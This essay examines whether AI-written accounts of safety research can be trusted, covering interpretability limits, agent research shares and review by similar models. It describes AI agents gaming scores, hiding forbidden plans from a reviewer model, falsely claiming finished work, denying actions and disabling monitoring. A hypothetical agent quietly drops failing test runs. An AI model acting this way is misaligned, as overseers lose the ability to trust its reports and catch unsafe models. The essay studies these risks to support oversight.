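Even for short prompts, interpretability gives an incomplete picture. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They traced a substitute with 30 million features that imitates part of the original model, and marked the remaining differences between the two as errors they couldn't interpret.

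The substitute also copies the original model's attention without explaining it. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information from one place in the text to another. Recognising a repeat means comparing one stretch of DNA with an earlier one, which probably relies heavily on attention. So the method could show that the model had detected a repeat but not how it made the comparison. An incomplete method also can't reliably rule things out. If researchers found no sign that Mythos 5 remembered something about phage enzymes, the memory might be in the part they couldn't see.

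Researchers also have to decide what a feature means and which ones to group together. Lindsey and colleagues made these choices before measuring the effects of their interventions, which protects against adjusting a label to fit the result, but a label can still be wrong from the start. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron, one of the model's own small computing units, that makes the word "John" more likely, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description, based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention John. A signal that responds to repeated DNA could likewise affect the output in a way its label doesn't suggest.

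Researchers even disagree about which units to study. Many current tools use a second model to extract features because single neurons often seemed to do several unrelated jobs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread much of this evidence and should study neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Until researchers settle this, it would be prudent to check important claims using both neurons and extracted features.

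The search for ART was also much larger than anything in these experiments. Constantin reports that it used 215.6 million tokens, while the kind of diagram behind the addition result explains a single output. One diagram for every 10,000 tokens would mean more than 21,000 diagrams. At the success rate for short prompts, about 5,400 would give satisfying insight, and long contexts full of DNA would probably be harder.

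Auditors don't need to explain every token, though. Activations don't carry over from one session to the next, so whatever the agents passed to each other should be in their messages, notes and files. This makes a transcript better for following an idea through the search. Auditors could use it to find the few moments that seem decisive, such as when the agent turned to the raw DNA and when it first mentioned the repeats, and then examine the model's activations only at those points.

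Only Anthropic can run these tests on Mythos 5, or allow someone else to, because they require the model's weights. The company is therefore the main source of internal evidence for its own claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their method for popular open models, and outsiders could use it to test whether those models detect ART arrays in published phage DNA. The results would show how unusual the ability is, but not what Mythos 5 did. An independent auditor could help test that by choosing the sequences, the moments in the transcript and the controls, and writing down what each outcome would mean before Anthropic ran the tests.

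## Why does this matter for safety research done by AI?

If Anthropic overstated how independently Claude found the ART repeats, the main harm is that a few biologists get less credit than they deserve. But AI companies also use agents to study whether AI models are safe. Much of this is alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A wrong account of that work could lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

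### How much of the research agents do

Nobody seems to have published a good figure for the share of safety research that AI does, so the nearest evidence is about AI research in general. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may explain only part of the rise.

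OpenAI also recorded a 77% increase in contributions to safety and alignment between January and September. The increase came mostly from people, since OpenAI linked it to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the 26%, so the figure is partly an AI's account of its own work. Outsiders also can't easily check how much faster this makes the company. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),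 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Google DeepMind was more reserved in October, when it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. By the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Either the lab changed quickly or the two statements are about different things.

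Companies' safety documents don't always mention what AI contributed. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, which describes the models and their safety tests, doesn't mention this.

### The argument

The worry about AI-written accounts of safety research has four premises and a conclusion:

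1. AI systems do a growing share of safety research.
2. Nobody can check many safety conclusions, such as "we looked for this failure and did not find it", from the result alone.
3. Reviewers therefore depend on the account of what the researchers tried.
4. AI-written accounts often omit or misstate what happened.
5. So a safety decision can rest on a story that nobody has checked.

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic make the first premise likely, though they don't measure safety research separately. The second is true because finding a failure leaves different evidence from not finding one. If an agent reports a prompt that makes a model reveal private data, anyone with access to the model can try the prompt. If the agent reports that it found no such prompt, there is nothing to try, so the report is only as reliable as the agent's search.

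The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes alignment work that is easy to evaluate from work that is hard to evaluate. Experiments are usually easier, because people can check them much as they check other empirical science. Conceptual work, such as arguing that a method will still be safe for far more capable systems, is harder. Carlsmith also distinguishes judging research by its output from judging it by the process that produced it. A clean test result looks easy to evaluate because it comes from an experiment, but its value depends almost entirely on the process.

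*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next one is safe. The plan has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Making that estimate involves tasks "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". For example, somebody has to judge how well a model's behaviour in artificial tests predicts its behaviour in real use.

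Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it and every individual study is correct. Several studies may share one mistaken assumption, and anyone who counts them as independent evidence will be too confident. In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and then gave it up. But a company may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds a similar mistake in the assessment.

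The third premise has exceptions, because some reviewers see more than the account. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Few other reviewers have the access that let METR disagree with the company on this specific point.

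The fourth premise rests on error rates from benchmarks, where most AI-written papers failed an integrity check under either judge. Those papers weren't safety reports, and the agents worked unsupervised. The conclusion is only that a safety decision can be based on an unchecked account, not that one has been.

### A model that passed its test

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to know whether a new model will send confidential files to an outside address if that helps it finish a task. The company asks an AI agent to design and run the test. The agent reports that the model sent no files in 300 scenarios.

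That sounds reassuring. If the model would send files with probability p in each scenario, independently, the chance of seeing no case in 300 is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

which drops below 5% once p is above about 1%. So the report seems to rule out a rate much higher than one in a hundred.

The sentence about 300 scenarios is true, but it leaves out how the agent selected and judged them. In the agent's first 50 scenarios, the model sent files four times. The agent decided that its instructions had been unclear and added a reminder that the files were confidential. It then ran 340 new scenarios and discarded 40 that ran out of time, although the model had already sent a file in six of them. A second copy of the tested model judged the remaining 300 by reading the final messages, and nobody looked at the commands.

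| What the reader must know | What happened | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | 50 earlier scenarios, with four failures | Every version of the scenarios, with dates, and the transcripts of all runs |
| Runs discarded | 40 runs, six with failures | The harness's own count of runs started, and the reason each one ended |
| Changes to the test | A reminder added after the first failures | The version history of the test, next to a plan registered in advance |
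| Who judged | A copy of the tested model, which saw only final messages | The judge's name, instructions and verdicts, and a sample that a person labelled |
| Which model took the test | A version from two weeks before release | An identifier for the model's weights, logged by the harness |

These records would show that the model sent files in 8% of the scenarios without a reminder, though with only 50 scenarios, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. With the reminder, it sent files in at least 6 of 340, or 1.8%. If the company releases a model only when the rate is below 1%, this model would pass based on the agent's sentence but fail based on the full record.

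The agent may not have meant to deceive anyone. Clarifying an ambiguous instruction is good practice, and testers often drop runs that time out. But both choices removed failures from the result, and the company's customers won't always remind the model that their files are confidential.

### Repeating the work

Repeating an important result may not be enough to check it. If a second team reruns the 300 scenarios with the same reminder and the same judge, it will probably get zero again and seem to confirm the report. To learn more, it has to write its own scenarios and look at the commands. This new search may take as much work as the first, and if it also finds nothing, readers will have to ask how hard the second team looked.

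Replication works much better when a study claims that something works. In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of agents working on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A strong model learns from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's full score − teacher's score).

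A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the student reached its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 hours combined) and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and the copies shared a forum.

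OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the agents had also found ways to game the score. The Decoder reported in its headline that the gain vanished in production. A reader who saw only the 0.97 would have expected a far more useful method. Trying the method elsewhere exposed the problem, and this was possible because the agents had claimed an improvement that others could look for. A second team has much less to check when the claim is that a model has no dangerous tendency.

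### Scores that are hard to fake

For some alignment tasks, a reader hardly needs the agent's account of how it got its result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules).

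Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and its colleagues' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline).

The evaluator combined scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't score well while neglecting one of them. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark was completely hidden from them. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

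The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). On the hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures the humans worked on. Anthropic reports a 20% margin on deception. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, a reader can accept that the methods work on these benchmarks without believing the agents' explanations of why they work.

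The agents sometimes tried to game the score. Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that random variation would raise the score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed proposals. Some methods fell into more than one of these categories. Only one flagged method, a resubmission that scored higher by luck, reached the top three for its task, and none became a reported result.

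That is a good record, although the 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that a more determined agent could choose favourable runs or tamper with the scoring.

More basically, these scores cover only failures for which somebody has built a benchmark. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a way this kind of research could go wrong. Another version of the study has a more modest and more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Before releasing a model, a company also has to judge that it has no serious failures beyond those the benchmarks cover. The account of the search matters most for that judgement, because there is no score for it.

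### Human researchers and newer models

Human safety researchers also write accounts that are neater than the work they describe, and the same argument applies to a person who writes "we found no sign of deception". Even if AI-written accounts were as reliable as human ones, there would still be a problem, because agents can produce far more of them than anyone can check.

Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to spot. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. Agents also make mistakes a person would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might save a test as "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer could read an accurate description of every scenario without learning the file's name.

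These points are argued rather than measured, and here too there is no human baseline. The agents at least leave a transcript, whereas a human tester who dropped bad runs without reporting it may have left no record of it.

It is also true that newer models report their work better. GPT-6 Astra satisfied 97.8% of the integrity criteria in *Into the Unknown*. But suppose that a safety report makes 40 statements about how the agent did the work, and that each has a 2.2% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is then

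1 − 0.978⁴⁰ ≈ 59%.

Most such errors would be harmless, but one of the 40 statements may be the number of discarded runs.

Models may also report less honestly when they can't do what they're asked. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29%. Both companies have since released better models. But an agent asked to show that an unsafe model is safe also has an impossible task, and it may not recognize it as impossible. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

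### When the reviewer is a similar model

People can't read everything that research agents produce, so companies use other models to review it. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code before training and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating afterwards. If Opus 4.8 tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake, all three steps may miss it.

Suppose that three AI reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same flaw is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose that they share a blind spot that covers 15% of flaws, and that each misses about 5.9% of the rest independently. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, but the chance that all three miss a flaw is

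0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 15%.

A report that "three reviewers found no problem" could describe either situation, and the two differ nearly twentyfold. Readers can't tell which one applies unless the report names the models that reviewed the work and describes what they were shown.

Models can sometimes criticise this kind of work well. Kirgis and colleagues gave their research agents a sub-agent that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it as a conference referee would. On the tabular-data project, the sub-agent objected, as Viet Nguyen did, that a few failed attempts don't rule out every detector. It never recommended accepting either paper, but both were poor, so this doesn't show that it could have recognised a good one.

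The research agents responded to this criticism mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without changing their approach. Another, more lenient AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. The equivalent in a safety report would be to cite the one reviewer who was satisfied.

Sometimes the AI is also doing research on other AI models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that if AI systems become able to fully build their successors, the methods for monitoring them and shaping their behaviour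 will matter much more.

A model could judge related models leniently without having any preference for them. If Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 have both learned to call unfinished work complete, Sonnet may not recognise this as a mistake when Opus does it. Bowkis and colleagues also mention evidence that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so hiding the author's name may not make a review blind. Chen and colleagues' results don't suggest that Sonnet favoured Opus, and the slight leniency that Claude Opus 5.5 showed towards Anthropic's agents in *Into the Unknown* could have been due to chance.

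Using a model from another developer as the reviewer should help, though probably less than it might seem, because most large models are trained on much of the same text. People share blind spots too. What the reviewer does matters at least as much. In the test with the confidential files, reading only the agent's report would reveal nothing about the first 50 scenarios, even to a competitor's model, but a person who writes 50 new scenarios before opening the report has a good chance of seeing the tested model send a file.
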